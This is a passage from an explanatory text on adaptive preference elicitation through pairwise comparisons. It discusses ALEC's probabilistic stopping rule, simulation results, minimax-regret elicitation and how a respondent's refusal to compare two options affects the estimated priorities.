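When two options are almost tied, finding out which is better can take many questions, even though choosing the wrong one would make little difference. The person therefore sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and accepts any option whose priority is no more than 5% below that of the best. For each rival, the program calculates the probability that the leading option falls short of it by more than the tolerance. It adds up these probabilities and stops if the total is 10% or less. The total usually overstates the risk, because more than one rival may beat the leading option by that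 much, and the sum then counts the same possibility more than once. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't invalidate the calculation, because the program bases each choice only on the answers it already has.

For each rival, the probability depends on the leader's lead divided by s√R, where s is the program's estimate of the noise. Contradictions among the answers affect the stopping rule through s. With the recommended settings,

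s² = (0.72 + sum of squared residuals) / (number of answers − n + 3)

A residual is the difference, on the logarithmic scale, between an answer and the fitted scores. The 0.72 represents a cautious initial assumption that s is 0.6. Answers that close loops without contradiction lower s, and contradictions raise it. The next table applies the rule to the three cottages after she has said that a is twice as good as b and b is three times as good as c.

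| Her answer about a and c | Priorities of a, b and c | s | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked yet | 6 : 3 : 1 | 0.60 | 25% |
| a is 6 times as good | 6 : 3 : 1 | 0.49 | 9% |
| a is 4 times as good | 4.6 : 2.6 : 1 | 0.51 | 14% |
| They are equally good | 1.8 : 1.7 : 1 | 0.77 | 60% |

Only the second row meets the 10% limit. In the last row, her answer lowers the program's confidence in its choice.

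A program can also use contradictions to prompt the person to check an answer. Csató and Bozóki give an example with six summer houses in which measured inconsistency, adjusted for the pairs not yet compared, jumps after the seventh of 15 answers. A program that monitors inconsistency could immediately ask the person to check the seventh answer. ALEC instead treats a typing error as general noise and asks more questions.

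In the simulations, a leader that had beaten every other option directly stayed in front in 83% to 96% of cases once the person had answered all the remaining pairs. Guaranteeing this without relying on probabilities requires very consistent answers. With 11 options, even a leader that wins every comparison by 9 to 1 is guaranteed to stay in front only if the inconsistency is no more than about a third of the level that researchers usually accept. With 11 or more options, almost none of the simulated leaders had this guarantee.

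### Fixed and re-ranked orders

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated 1,000 people in each of nine conditions. For four of those conditions, the table shows how often each method had found the truly best option after 2n questions.

| Options | σ | Random | Harker's original rule | Fixed order | Harker's rule, revised | ALEC | All pairs asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.3 | 75% | 78% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 81% |
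| 11 | 0.3 | 66% | 69% | 73% | 75% | 74% | 77% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 61% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 68% | 76% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 44% | 50% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 68% |

The fixed order uses the same list as ALEC but never updates it. Re-ranking made almost no difference with seven options, but with 15 it raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points after the first eight additional questions. This is probably because the first ranking rests on only 15 noisy answers and often puts the wrong option first. A fixed list then starts by comparing that option with all the others. The advantage disappeared when the researchers drew the true priorities in a way that more often made one option far better than the rest.

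ALEC beat random questioning in all nine conditions, by 4 to 12 points. In 1987, Harker proposed asking about the pair whose answer would change the estimated priorities most. ALEC was significantly more accurate than this rule in five of the six conditions with 11 or 15 options. But Harker's calculation depends on which option in a pair is written first. A revised version without this flaw did about as well as ALEC, with no significant difference in any condition after 2n questions.

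Other researchers work out a good order before the first question. In *Optimal sequences for pairwise comparisons*, Szádoczki and Bozóki (2025) found such sequences for up to six options. Whenever the person quits, the estimated priorities are, on average, as close as possible to those from a full set of answers. In *An experimental approach*, Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2025) tested such patterns on people who compared six colours, and the results supported the patterns. These sequences suit an online survey that many people abandon halfway. They are less suitable for finding a single winner, because they spread questions over all the options. In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's simulations, a method that reduced the total resistance of the circuit did well on the overall ranking but found the best option less often than ALEC.

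### How much the stopping rule saved

With 11 or 15 options, the recommended rule reduced the number of additional questions by 11% to 36%, compared with always asking the maximum of 2n. It reduced the total, including the initial questions, by 8% to 24%. For 15 options, the total averaged 35 to 42 questions instead of 45.

The stopping rule ended only 28% to 70% of the runs, and the rest reached the maximum number of comparisons without meeting the 10% limit. In many of those, the top options were probably nearly tied. A 5% tolerance is small compared with the noise, so with σ at 0.3, if the top two of 15 options had the same estimated score after all 105 comparisons, the total would still be above 30%.

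When the rule ended a run, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5% of the time, just under the nominal 10%. That maximum occurred in the noisiest condition with 15 options, and its margin of error runs from 6.6% to 13.5%. It rose to about 17% when the program initially assumed that s was 0.3 but the true noise was 0.5. The 10% limit is therefore reliable only if the program doesn't start by assuming too little noise.

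All the respondents were simulated, and their errors were independent and equally large on every pair. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point out that real people get tired and that their earlier answers may influence later ones. They say the main next step is an experiment with real users.

### Minimising the worst possible loss

An older approach doesn't use probabilities. In *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) start from all the utility functions that fit the person's answers so far. For each option, the program finds the largest loss she could suffer by accepting it under any of those functions, called its maximum regret. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and asks questions until that regret falls below a chosen level.

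Suppose a tenant puts a weight of w on space and 1 − w on a short commute, and the program has no information about w.

| Flat | Space | Commute | Worst loss at the start | Worst loss if she prefers the medium flat to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and distant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Small and close | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The program first recommends the medium flat. Boutilier and colleagues suggest comparing the recommended option with the rival that could cause the largest loss. Here the large and small flats tie, so suppose the program asks about the large one. If she prefers the large flat, w is at least 0.6, which makes the large flat best and ends the questioning. If she prefers the medium one, the program recommends the small flat instead, with a worst loss of 0.2. One more question, comparing the small and medium flats, then determines which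 flat is best.

This guarantee is stronger than ALEC's 10%, but it holds only if every answer is true. Suppose she cares only about her commute and presses the wrong key on the first question. The program then reports that the large flat is certainly best, although choosing it would give her the maximum possible loss of 1. Later answers would not reveal the mistake, because the program presents only questions for which either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. With ALEC's loops, a mistake can at least cause a visible contradiction.

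Boutilier and colleagues tested their approach with questions about whether a utility exceeds some value, and left comparisons of whole outcomes for later work. In a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown utilities, 80 questions reduced the worst possible loss from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2%. A method that always halved the largest remaining uncertainty did poorly, partly because some of its questions were about cars that no one could rent.

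*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes two further limitations. Minimax regret measures how good a recommendation is once the questions are over, but it doesn't limit in advance how many questions will be needed. Regret that is small for one set of options also may not be small for another, so the program may have to ask more questions if a new flat comes on the market.

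### What a refusal would do to ALEC

Boutilier and colleagues mention that a person who is nearly indifferent may say "I don't know", and suggest recording that the two utilities are close. ALEC does not offer this answer and cannot record that two options are incomparable. If someone refused to answer, the pair would remain the first unasked one on the list, so the program would ask the same question again.

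The simplest fix is to skip the pair and go on to the next. Researchers who work with ratio judgements have long allowed missing comparisons. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, repeat Harker's reasons for leaving a comparison out, which include limited knowledge and moral unwillingness to make it. Takeda and Yu, in *Eliciting the Relative Weights from Incomplete Reciprocal Matrices*, simulated people who were much less sure of some answers than others. Skipping the least certain pairs reduced the error in the weights by 5% to 14%. When the simulated people were equally sure of every pair, asking about all of them worked better.

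Skipping a pair reduces ALEC's precision somewhat, but later questions can make up for it. If the leader and its closest rival have both been compared with the same k other options, the resistance between them is at most 2/k, so two such options are enough to match a single direct answer. With 15 options and all 13 others compared with both, the resistance is 0.15. It would be 0.13 if she had also answered the direct question.

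Refusals among the initial questions do more damage because they can disconnect the options. At the 3% refusal rate in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, a person has a 65% chance of answering all 14 connecting questions. At the 30% rate in the kidney study, the chance is below 1%, so the program would nearly always need replacement questions. If the person refused every question about one option, the program could not score that option.

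Recording a refusal as "equally good" would keep the options connected, but it adds a measurement she never made. Suppose she says that a is twice as good as b and c is three times as good as b, but refuses to compare a with c. If the program skips the pair, c leads a by 50% and the total probability in the stopping rule stays at 42%. If it records a tie, c's lead shrinks to 14%, yet the total falls to 39%, which means that her refusal has slightly raised the program's confidence in c.

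Skipping the pair is better, but the program still concludes that c is one and a half times as good as a. That is a fair estimate if she refused because she was unsure of the ratio. If she finds a and c incomparable, there is no ratio to estimate, and further questions about other pairs will make the program more certain of a ranking she doesn't have. It could eventually meet the 10% limit and recommend c alone, when it should have shown her both.
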